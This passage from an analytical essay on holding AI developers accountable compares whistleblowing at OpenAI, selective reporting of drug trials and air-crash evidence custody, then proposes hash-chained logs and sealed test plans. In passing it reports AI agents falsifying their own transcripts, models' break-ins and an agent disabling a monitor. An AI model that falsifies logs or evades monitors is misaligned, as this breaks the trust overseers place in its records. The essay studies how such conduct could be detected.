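Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar complained about the second of these in a letter of 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they wrote that OpenAI's reply of 31 August to an earlier letter had not mentioned the employees' warnings. Whether the omission was evasive depends partly on what Casar had asked, but nobody outside could have noticed it without knowing about the emails.

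A logging system might not have helped, because the emails were about a decision by executives, not a model's behaviour. METR and Redwood could not have found the emails, because OpenAI had excluded its own handling of the incident from their inquiry.

The dismissals may make such disclosures rarer even if OpenAI was justified. Suppose five employees know that a report omits an important warning, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 83%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance falls to 23%. Colleagues who have watched the same dismissals are unlikely to decide independently, so the real figure could be lower.

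There is only weak evidence that staff have become more afraid. Korbak says that former colleagues told him they now fear talking to third parties and raising safety concerns. He has a grievance, and the colleagues are anonymous, though people who were afraid to speak would be unlikely to give their names. OpenAI says that its researchers argue about safety every day and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes a memo in which a research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. But employees who don't know which act led to the dismissals can't easily tell how to avoid being dismissed themselves.

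### From exit agreements to whistleblowing policies

OpenAI's earlier rules restricted people after they left. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or disclose that the terms existed, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity so he could criticise the company.

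Sam Altman apologised, and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published documents he had signed that gave the company broad power over former employees' equity. His signature does not prove that he knew, because an executive can sign a long legal document without understanding every clause. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

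The episode set off a wider campaign. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "Right to Warn". They asked developers not to make agreements that forbid criticism; to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body; to support a culture of open criticism; and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details of what the companies had done wrong. Confidentiality agreements could explain the lack of detail, but readers had no way to check whether they did.

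Developers have since adopted some of this. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline and in October 2024 published its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation. The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2025 index that, of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The institute noted that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its exit agreements. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

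A published policy lets an employee or a court compare what the company did with what it promised. It is much less useful when a company says it dismissed someone for mishandling information and not for raising a concern. The same dispute arose when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. A policy can't settle such a case unless an impartial person can see both the information and the messages.

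### Rules for talking to assessors

OpenAI has legitimate reasons for secrecy. A new model design may be worth billions of dollars, and one sentence can be enough to leak it. An employee who correctly identifies a safety problem may still misjudge which details are safe to share. A company that couldn't dismiss anyone for passing on secrets would also hesitate to let outsiders in. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

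The same fact can be both a company secret and a safety concern, for example that a design hides more of a model's reasoning. Anthropic excludes model architectures from what its staff should share with METR, so an employee worried about such a design would have to stay silent or tell someone else.

Even so, a clear exclusion is easier to follow than an unclear norm, because employees can tell in advance what would break it. Korbak has called for explicit rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules could list the forbidden subjects, give staff and assessors a shared channel that saves messages, and appoint someone to answer questions about borderline cases in writing. With such rules, OpenAI could have shown what the researchers did wrong, or the researchers could have shown that they had permission.

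OpenAI's November agreements are clearer than whatever norms applied in the summer, but they give the company more control. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and Apollo needs an attestation or independent evidence to publish what those employees say. thezvi argues that the earlier dismissals could further discourage staff from sharing information with assessors.

When employees are not allowed to share a concern with an assessor, the board is usually the only route left. Telling the board does not leak trade secrets to a competitor, but staff need to be able to reach it without going through the executives they are complaining about. Staff at OpenAI could not always do this. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the investigation before Altman's return to the board in March 2024 gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew.

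## Drug trials: what changed when outsiders obtained the raw data

Outsiders can sometimes discover what a company left out without its staff's help if somebody else holds the original evidence, as regulators often do in medicine. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. Before each trial starts, the company files a protocol, the plan for what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. Afterwards it hands over the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians check the analysis. Researchers can therefore compare the trials that companies ran with those that doctors read about.

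### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the journal articles on those trials. When they couldn't find an article, they asked the manufacturer about one, eventually by certified letter.

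| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all these articles would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared successful. The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) successful.

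The articles also made the drugs look more effective. Researchers often express a drug's advantage over placebo as an effect size, measured in standard deviations, so that they can combine trials that used different scales. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher. If patients' scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, those effect sizes correspond to advantages of 2.5 and 3.3 points.

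Missing trials account for only part of this inflation. For the published trials alone, the FDA's data give an effect of 0.37. Leaving out unfavourable trials added about 0.06, and the way the articles reported the remaining trials added about 0.04 more. In the 11 recast trials, the drug had failed on the main outcome named in the protocol, and the article highlighted a different, positive result. Nine of these articles omitted the main outcome entirely. A developer could list every safety test it had run and still mislead readers in the same way, unless it had said beforehand which result would be the main outcome.

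Each of the 12 antidepressants beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its trials, so the study does not show that the drugs are useless. It also does not show who was responsible for the missing results, since companies may have held them back to protect a product and journal editors may have rejected them as dull. Editors are less likely to be responsible for the recast trials, because authors normally decide which result to put first. The count of unpublished trials is probably a little too high, because the team excluded articles that covered several trials.

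Even accurate articles can have misleading abstracts. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extends the sample to 105 trials, of which the FDA considered 52 negative or questionable. Only 15 of those appeared in a journal as negative, and in five of the 15 the abstract still concluded that the treatment worked. The problem extends beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a literature review, lists examples from 40 medical conditions.

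### Newer drugs

In a follow-up with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published as negative, six were not published, and two were published together in one article with a positive conclusion.

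That article shows how much an analyst can improve the reported results without inventing any data. Neither trial had succeeded on its own. The article pooled them and handled patients who dropped out with a different method from the main one in the FDA's files. The combined result was statistically significant, but would not have been with the original method. The article did report the two disappointing individual results, starting on the fifth page of the results section.

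Reporting had still improved. The share of negative trials that journals presented as negative rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. (The 11% is 4 of 37 trials; the 2008 paper reports 3 of 36, or 8%, but the improvement is large either way.) The inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The inflation disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, but those are the doses that did well, so this test makes the reporting look better.

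Public registration may have contributed, since a company may find it harder to leave a trial unpublished when anyone can look it up. The team's list gives a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 were published in a journal in some form. The eight trials without one listed include all six that were unpublished. But five of those six concerned one drug, vilazodone, so the pattern could reflect how that drug's backers behaved.

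### Three levels of access

The FDA's reviews gave these researchers a list of trials and their main results. To check how a company had described side effects, they would have needed more detailed records. A journal article contains what its authors chose to include in a few pages. A clinical study report is the company's full account of a trial, with the protocol, statistical tables and lists of individual patients' results in its appendices. The most detailed records are individual patient data, including the case report forms on which doctors recorded what happened to each patient. These forms are the closest equivalent in a drug trial to an AI agent's transcripts.

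Some reviewers now start from the second level. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) did this in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, a review for Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence. They assessed oseltamivir (Tamiflu) and related flu drugs, which public health agencies had already stockpiled. They set out to use study reports of published and unpublished trials, along with regulators' comments, and searched the journals mainly to check that nobody other than the manufacturers had published a trial.

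Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil), can be compared at all three levels. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, enrolled 275 depressed adolescents between 1994 and 1997 and gave them paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. In a 2001 journal article, the psychiatrist Martin Keller and his co-authors concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* and concluded that the drug was neither effective nor safe.

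### Study 329: did the drug work?

The two teams agreed on the numbers but disagreed about whether paroxetine worked. Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancies between their efficacy figures and those in the company's study report. The protocol named two main outcomes, both based on a standard depression scale. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant and was well below the 4 points the protocol treated as clinically meaningful.

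The 2001 article had also reported that neither main outcome was statistically significant. Its favourable conclusion relied on four other measures that the protocol did not mention. An outsider with a copy of the protocol could have spotted this without seeing any patient records.

In Keller, Birmaher and colleagues' *Response from the authors of the original Study 329* (2016), ten of the original authors defended the four measures. They wrote that the academics, not the company, had added the measures because specialists had come to doubt that the standard scale suited young patients. They said this happened before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. If so, they could not have chosen the measures for their favorable results.

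The company's study report also dates the measures to about two months before the trial was unblinded. But it does not include the analysis plan it refers to, and Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for a document from the time and never received one. The trial's rules required the researchers to file any change as an amendment, and they filed none for these measures. The original authors may be telling the truth, but they can't prove it, whereas a dated entry in a public register would have settled the question.

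### Study 329: was it safe?

For side effects, the more detailed records made a large difference:

| Source | Adverse events on paroxetine | Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, paroxetine / placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 265 | 5 / 1 |
| Company's summary in the study report | 338 | 7 / 1 |
| Patient lists in the study report, recoded by the 2015 team | 481 | 11 / 2 |
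| Case report forms of 31 paroxetine patients | 23 more | – |

Several ordinary decisions produced these differences. The 2001 paper listed only events that affected at least 5% of patients. The 2015 paper also counted events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug. The company's coding system recorded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a term few readers would connect with a suicide attempt.

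The article's categories hid the size of another difference between paroxetine and placebo. The article put psychiatric problems under "nervous system", together with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. This gave 115 events on paroxetine, nearly twice the 65 on placebo. Without the headaches and dizziness, there were 61 on paroxetine, about four times the 15 on placebo, in groups of similar size. A developer could obscure an AI agent's misbehaviour in the same way, by counting attempts to disable a monitor together with harmless formatting errors as "instruction-following failures".

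Whether the difference in suicidal behaviour is statistically significant depends on who coded the cases. The article counted 5 patients with suicidal behaviour among the 93 on paroxetine and 1 among the 87 on placebo. If paroxetine had no effect, a difference at least that unlikely would occur by chance about 21% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The figure is 7% for the study report's count of 7 against 1 and 2% for the reanalysis's 11 against 2, and only the last is below the usual 5% threshold. Le Noury and colleagues deliberately ran no such tests on harms, and they acknowledge that other coders might classify some cases differently.

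Most of the extra events came from lists in the study report's appendices, which GSK had put on its website. Finding them mainly required someone willing to read the lists and recode the events. The case report forms added fewer events, but they showed that the company's lists were incomplete. For the 31 paroxetine patients whose forms the team checked, the forms recorded 159 events and the lists recorded 136.

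### How far to trust the reanalysis

The original authors objected that the reanalysts were biased. One reanalyst, David Healy, had been an expert witness against GSK in paroxetine cases, and a law firm had paid another, Jon Jureidini, to analyse company documents for a class action over this trial. Le Noury and colleagues declared both interests. An academic who has testified that a drug is dangerous also has a reputation to protect, so independence from the company did not make the reanalysts neutral. They partly made up for this by publishing the study reports, detailed tables and computer code so others could check their work.

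Keller and colleagues also argued that Le Noury and colleagues had used a coding system that did not exist at the time of the trial, and had known which drug each patient received. The first point is a fair defence of the original authors' honesty, but "emotional lability" is still not a good description of a suicide attempt. Le Noury and colleagues contradict the second point, writing that they did all their coding blind, from the original descriptions.

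Another objection was that the FDA's analysis of Study 329 alone had found no significant increase in suicidal behaviour. But the confidence interval that Keller and colleagues cite runs from 0.42 to 33.21 times the risk on placebo, so the trial was far too small to rule out a large increase. When the FDA pooled trials of this type of antidepressant in young people, the risk was about twice that on placebo. This supports the reanalysts' concern, but it does not settle whether doctors should prescribe such drugs to adolescents, since the drugs may also help some patients.

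GSK controlled much of the reanalysts' access. It approved their analysis plan and, after negotiation, gave them access to about 77,000 pages of case report forms through a remote desktop. The software was so awkward that effectively only one person could do the work, and they therefore read the forms of only 93 of the 275 patients, those who had dropped out or become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing. In one form, an inserted page marked pages 114 to 223 as absent without explanation.

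These conditions resemble those at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, except that the reanalysts chose their own sample. That sample suited a search for harms, but it means the 23 extra events can't be scaled up to the whole trial.

### Who wrote the article, and who corrected it

The 2001 article named academic psychiatrists as its authors, but they may not have written much of it. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents released in a lawsuit show that a writer at a medical communications firm produced every draft from a summary of the company's study report, with limited input from the named authors. The article credits her with "editorial assistance". The named authors, Keller and colleagues, deny that it was ghostwritten. They say that academics designed the trial, but someone else could still have drafted the article.

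GSK told the reanalysts that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors, and disagreed that the article was misleading. The authors may have been sincere. They knew that paroxetine worked in adults and saw adolescents' scores move in the right direction, so they may have interpreted a weak result optimistically. Wishful thinking and commercial interest would have pushed them toward the same conclusion.

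The journal that published the article on Study 329 was slow to act after the exposure. New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud in 2004 over its paediatric paroxetine trials, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a range of charges, including an allegation that it had helped to prepare and distribute a misleading article about Study 329. The journal attached its first warning to the article on 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then other publications had cited the article 451 times.

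The warning says that people have raised concerns but doesn't describe them. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, without ruling on whether the article was accurate. The journal's own review was still open in April, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). Access to the data let outsiders publish a rival account, but it gave them no power to correct or retract the original.

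### Registration and its enforcement

Medicine's main remedy is to make companies publicly register their trials before they know the results. A US register of trials opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that member journals would publish only trials registered in advance. In 2005, registrations rose by 73% in five months. The editors had no legal power, but researchers and companies wanted to publish in their journals.

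In 2007 Congress required companies to register many trials and to post basic results in a public database. Registration alone would show only that a trial took place, not what it found.

Compliance with the rules on registering and reporting trials has been poor. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the authorities had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected, and they blamed a lack of political will. Many journals that required advance registration still published trials registered late or not at all. Another group's study of depression trials found that rates of proper registration and reporting had improved but were still very low years after both became mandatory.

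It is hard to say how much of the improvement in antidepressant reporting came from the rules, because lawsuits and critical research had drawn attention to these drugs in particular, and a public scorecard had begun rating companies' openness. Turner and colleagues think the rules played a major part but accept that reporting might have improved without them. Concern for reputation may have contributed to the original problem, and then to the improvement once outsiders could detect the problem.

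They see more promise in Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study based on its question and methods, before there are any results. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, though few major medical journals did. Before running any tests, an outside evaluator and an AI developer could similarly agree on a test plan and commit to publishing the results.

### Why an AI safety test is harder to pin down

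Researchers could compare the share of antidepressant trials that appeared positive in journals (94%) with the share the FDA judged positive (51%) only because the FDA's files gave them a near-complete list of trials. Outsiders have no such list of a developer's safety tests, so they can't calculate the equivalent gap for system cards.

Listing every test would also be harder for AI than for drugs. Study 329 took three years to recruit its patients, and its protocol changed twice, in minor ways. An AI team can rewrite a prompt, test it and discard it within a day. Most such changes are ordinary debugging, and a rule that treated each one as a new trial would fill the register with trivial entries. But a rule that covered only final tests would still let developers pick the best of many attempts. A workable rule might let them experiment freely, but require them to commit to the test, the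 model version and the main measure before any run they intend to cite as evidence of safety.

Outcomes are also less clearly defined in AI safety research than in drug trials. Doctors agree on what a death or a hospital admission is and share a dictionary for most other side effects, though they may argue about how to code a suicidal gesture. AI researchers don't have an equally settled vocabulary for deception or sabotage, so even a complete set of transcripts would leave them with many coding disputes like those over Study 329.

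Outsiders can repeat a test of an AI model, which gives AI safety one advantage over medicine. Nobody can treat the same 275 adolescents again under the same conditions, so every later dispute about Study 329 has depended on old records. If a developer keeps a copy of the model and the test, an outsider could run the test another thousand times, change the prompt and see whether the behaviour persists. If the developer deletes the model or withholds it, outsiders have only the records, and they need to know that nobody has altered them.

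## Independent custody: flight recorders, missing records and tamper-evident logs

Air-crash investigators can't repeat a crash, so they depend on wreckage and recordings. To protect this evidence, a public body takes custody of it from the companies involved.

### Who controls the evidence after a crash

ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, sets the international rules in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024). The country where an accident happens must protect the evidence and keep the aircraft in safe custody for as long as the investigation needs it. Every country must also have an investigation authority independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. The lead investigator has "unrestricted control" over the wreckage, the flight recorders and other relevant material, and the investigating country arranges for the recorders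 to be read. *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), as the UK applies it, makes the investigation authority itself responsible for custody.

The manufacturer takes part in a subordinate role. Its home country may send a representative, and the manufacturer may propose technical advisers who work under the representative. They can examine the wreckage, be present when the recorders are read, receive copies of documents and join discussions of the causes. In return, they must hand over all the relevant information they have and keep the investigation's progress and findings secret unless the investigating country agrees otherwise.

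Manufacturers can also comment on the draft report through their governments, usually within 30 days. The investigating country must either change the draft to reflect a government's comments or, if that government prefers, append them to the report. Appended comments let readers see a disagreement, but readers may be unable to tell what changed in the draft, as in the Hugging Face investigation. But nobody outside the investigating country can block the report, and that country should publish it within twelve months if possible.

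Under ICAO rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Countries must never release cockpit audio to the public, and they may release witness statements for other uses only if they decide the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. ICAO worries that people would otherwise stop talking openly to investigators.

A public investigator can also have a reputation to protect, for instance when the state owns the airline. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* describes new measures for such cases, under which a country may hand the investigation to another country or invite others to observe it. ICAO's governing council also approved a clarification that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence, so that authorities do not read the rules as allowing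 limits on that access.

### A recording that nobody saved

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening for an optional emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the Alaska Airlines crew landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency responsible for transport accidents, led the investigation. According to its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

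The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it continued to record after landing until someone cut its power. Under Alaska Airlines' manual, pilots were supposed to do this by pulling a circuit breaker, but the pilots on this flight didn't, and maintenance staff got there too late. The surviving audio starts about an hour and 20 minutes after the blowout, so investigators couldn't tell whether anything besides the noise had stopped the captain and a flight attendant from talking over the intercom.

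There is no sign that anyone lost the recording on purpose. The NTSB blamed the airline's procedures. The airline held the recording during the hours when it could still have been saved, and the NTSB's team did not reach Portland until the following afternoon, too late for the rules on custody to preserve the audio.

The NTSB lists 22 investigations since 2018 that were hampered because a recorder had overwritten useful audio. In 2002 it had urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, to make airlines switch off the recorder after a serious event, but the FAA only advised them to do so. In 2018 the NTSB asked for recorders that hold 25 hours of audio. Congress made them compulsory in 2024 and allowed six years to refit older aircraft.

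The other evidence from the aircraft survived. The flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and altitude, held 68 hours of data. Another recorder, which airlines install voluntarily for their own use, covered the last nine flights. The data helped show how vibration could have gradually moved the plug upward. The NTSB's laboratory found no damage from bolts around the bolt holes, which showed that the bolts were missing before the plug moved.

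The investigators could also test the intact plug on the other side of the aircraft. They removed its bolts and found that lifting it still took more than 150 pounds of force. By contrast, METR and Redwood could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

### The records Boeing could not produce

The NTSB had much more trouble finding out what had happened in Boeing's factory at Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023, staff there noticed five faulty rivets beside the plug. Somebody had to take out the plug's bolts and open it so that workers could reach the rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for restoring the plug and triggered an inspection. Boeing searched its systems and found no sign that anyone had created one. Its security cameras might have shown who did the work, but it kept the video for only 30 days, and the accident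 happened more than three months later.

The investigators reconstructed the events from repair records, internal messages, texts, photographs, timecards, entry logs and interviews. They established that the plug was open on the morning of 18 September and that somebody closed it between 17:10 and about 18:39 the next day. The later time comes from a texted photograph that shows the plug closed and the three visible bolt positions empty.

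Investigators never learned who opened or closed the plug, and nobody who gave a statement claimed to know. Entry logs showed five members of the door team at the aircraft on the morning somebody opened the plug, but a Boeing executive testified that employees didn't usually log in when working in their normal area, so the logs were a poor guide to who was there.

Confusion explains the missing removal record better than concealment does. Boeing's instructions on when to write one were more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions, and Boeing had struggled for at least ten years to get staff to follow them. After the accident, however, fear may have kept people quiet. Some employees told the NTSB that they worried about reprisals for speaking up, and the NTSB noted that anyone who knew more might therefore not feel comfortable saying so.

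The most useful factory evidence came from a system that Boeing did not treat as part of the aircraft's official production records. Staff used it to ask each other for help, and Boeing kept the messages for the life of the aircraft plus ten years. One message, dated the day before somebody opened the plug, warned, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first," which shows that at least some staff knew the rule. Someone investigating an AI system with complete transcripts but no staff messages could miss such evidence.

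Independent custody gave the NTSB reliable physical evidence, but the agency could not recover a record that nobody had written or a video that Boeing had deleted. The NTSB could demand documents and question witnesses at a hearing, which METR and Redwood could not. It still relied on Boeing to search its own systems for the removal record, and that search depended on someone at Boeing knowing where to look.

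### When Boeing spoke to the press

The NTSB lets companies and unions join an investigation as parties if they sign an agreement. In this case the parties included Boeing, the airline, the company that built the fuselage, and three unions. Parties contribute expertise and see evidence as the investigation develops, but they may not release that evidence or publicly analyse the causes.

On 25 June 2024, a Boeing executive did both at a press briefing. Two days later, the NTSB announced in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) that Boeing would remain a party but lose access to the information the investigation produced. The NTSB would also subpoena Boeing to appear at an August hearing, where the company could not question other participants. It planned to give details of the disclosures to the Justice Department, which was already investigating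 Boeing.

The NTSB complained that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for the door-plug work. The NTSB's final report instead blamed Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. Drawing attention away from management would have suited Boeing, but the company may not have meant to deflect blame. Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information* quotes Boeing as saying that it regretted some of its comments, which it had "intended to make clear our responsibility in the accident".

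The NTSB's rules gave the investigators control over what the company could disclose, the reverse of the balance of power at OpenAI in 2026.

A drawback of this arrangement is that the public hears less from the company while waiting for the final report. The NTSB took over 17 months to publish its final report, well past ICAO's target, while METR and Redwood needed four weeks. A preliminary report can give the public some information sooner, and ICAO recommends publishing one within 30 days of an accident that attracts a lot of attention. AI investigators would need something similar, since a developer could release several new models in 17 months.

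Boeing also did some of the technical analysis. Its engineers helped to model how the plug had moved and reviewed which bolts would have been enough to hold it. A critic could say that this gave the company under investigation a chance to influence the findings. J. Todd Inman, a member of the NTSB's board, argued in a statement attached to the report that the system brings in critical data while the agency stays independent. He was defending his own agency, but the findings support him. In them, the NTSB severely criticised Boeing and also the FAA, whose own investigators might have hesitated to do so.

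### How a hash chain works

In AI, an investigator could arrive months after an incident. The developer may not notice the incident for weeks, and it controls the logs throughout. A hash chain, applied as each log entry is written, can make later changes detectable without revealing the contents to outsiders.

A hash function turns any text into a short code, which serves as the text's fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same fingerprint.

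In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is a log with three entries and invented, shortened fingerprints:

| Entry | Text | The fingerprint covers | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent starts the task | Entry 1 | a41c |
| 2 | Agent switches off the monitor | Entry 2 and a41c | 7e90 |
| 3 | Agent reports success | Entry 3 and 7e90 | c25b |

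The developer sends c25b to an outsider and keeps the log. If an employee later changes entry 2 to "Agent checks the monitor", its fingerprint changes from 7e90 to, say, 19d3. Entry 3's fingerprint also covers entry 2's fingerprint, so it changes too, from c25b to 4f08. An investigator who asks for the log and recalculates the chain gets 4f08 instead of the outsider's c25b. The investigator then knows that somebody has altered the log, but not which entry.

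The outsider is essential because anyone who controls the whole log can quickly recalculate every fingerprint and present a new chain that looks valid.

A longer fingerprint is also harder to forge. Four characters of this kind allow only 65,536 combinations, so a forger could try small changes of wording until one produced c25b. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives 64 characters and about 10⁷⁷ combinations, far too many to search.

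The developer can still change an entry before it sends the fingerprint, but if it sends one every minute, it has at most a minute to do so. A year of these fingerprints would take up about 17 megabytes.

The chain could also protect a log from the agents it describes. In the Hugging Face case, agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. To catch this, a system the agents can't access would have to record each action and calculate its fingerprint immediately. If the agents can write to the log before the fingerprint is calculated, the chain will preserve whatever they wrote.

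A hash chain can't ensure that records are true or complete, as events at Boeing's factory show. On 6 September 2023, a contract mechanic signed off the five rivets as replaced, but Boeing's inspectors found the same day that they were "just painted over". His employer said he had confused two aircraft. A hash chain would have preserved his false entry, and it could not have supplied the removal record, because nobody wrote one.

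A chain also can't force a company to hand anything over. If Boeing had lodged fingerprints of its security video, the NTSB could have proved that the video had existed but could not have watched it. An AI developer could chain the logs of nine servers and not mention a tenth. Omitting one entry from a chained log is harder, because the remaining entries would no longer produce the right fingerprint.

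### Sealed test plans

Fingerprints can also show that a developer planned a test before it knew the result. In this method, called a sealed commitment, the developer writes down which version of the model it will test, how it will run the test, how many times, and which result will count as the main one. It adds a long random number, calculates the fingerprint of the whole document and sends only the fingerprint to an outsider. Without the random number, a competitor could guess likely plans and check whether their fingerprints matched.

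After the test, the developer publishes the plan and the random number. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the plan has not changed.

Sealed plans would make it much harder to run many tests and report only the best results. If a developer seals 30 plans and publishes ten, readers know that 20 are missing, though not what they contain. Some may be unpublished because the test was cancelled or concerns biological weapons. A rule could let the developer show the most sensitive plans to an outside assessor in private, but require it to account for every plan by a fixed date.

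A developer could cheat by running the test first and sealing the plan afterwards. To prevent this, the outsider could wait until it has the fingerprint, then send a random number that decides which questions the test uses. The developer could not have run that exact test beforehand, though it could have practised on similar questions.

Sealing also would not reveal a test if the developer never lodged a plan for it. Readers could therefore give little weight to good results from unsealed tests, much as medical journals decided to reject unregistered trials.

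Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand, but testing software could calculate and send the fingerprint automatically. Staff would only have to write the plan, which a careful team would do anyway.

### Who should hold the logs?

A chain shows whether a log has changed, but somebody still has to keep the log. There are at least four ways to arrange this:

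| Arrangement | What it secures | What can still go wrong | Secrecy and privacy | Volume and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its logs for a required period | The logs should exist when someone asks for them | The company alters, loses or selects records | Little added risk | Storage only |
| An outsider also holds fingerprints | Outsiders can detect changes | The company deletes or refuses to show the log | Outsiders learn little beyond when logging took place | Very low |
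| An outsider holds encrypted copies | A copy survives deletion by the company | The company withholds the key, or a thief obtains both copy and key | Depends on who controls the key | Higher, since someone must store and guard everything |
| A public body takes the record after an incident | Investigators control the evidence | They arrive too late or do not know what to ask for | The body sees secrets and personal data | High for each case, but only for serious incidents |

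A retention period should be longer than the time an incident may go unnoticed. Thirty days was too short for Boeing's video, and it would often be too short for AI. When Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins at the end of July 2026, the earliest dated from April.

I think fingerprints are worth having almost regardless of what else a company does, because they cost so little and reveal so little.

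If the outsider's copy is encrypted, it is harder to decide who should hold the key. The company could make the copy useless by deleting the key if it had the only one, while an outsider with sole control of the key could read everything. One solution is to split the key between the company, the outsider and a court so that any two of them can open the copy. The company and the outsider could then open it for an ordinary review, and the court could help the outsider open it if the company refused.

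Copies also give attackers another target. A developer's transcripts may contain unreleased code, working methods of breaking into computers, or clues to how it trains its models. The developer could reduce the risk by sending only the logs of internal agents and safety tests, which should contain far less customer data than ordinary chats. Privacy law may require a company to delete some personal data. If the chain covers only a fingerprint of each personal passage, computed after adding a random number to the passage, the company can delete the passage later without breaking the chain.

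Keeping transcripts takes fairly little storage. A news report compared the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation to about 10,000 novels. At 600 kilobytes a novel, that is 6 gigabytes for about 1,300 transcripts. Fifty thousand transcripts of the same length would take up about 230 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Complete copies of the computers the agents used would need far more space, and so would customers' conversations. Reading the material also costs much more than storing it, and the investigators used $400,000 of computing to do it.

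A public body could secure the evidence without stopping a developer's work. ICAO recommends that investigators keep only copies of records where possible, which is much easier with logs than with an aircraft. The model itself is harder to hand over, because a stolen copy could be worth billions of dollars. The developer could keep it locked on its own premises and lodge a fingerprint of its files with the public body. Investigators who tested the model later could check that it was the same one.

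### An investigator for AI incidents

METR's July 2026 proposal addresses part of this. According to The Decoder, outsiders would lead or review the most serious investigations, but the companies would still keep the records. An investigator modelled on the NTSB would have legal power to obtain the evidence and publish without the company's permission.

Progress in 2026 came from developers voluntarily giving outsiders access, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face attack. That arrangement gave no outsider a right to the evidence after the next incident.

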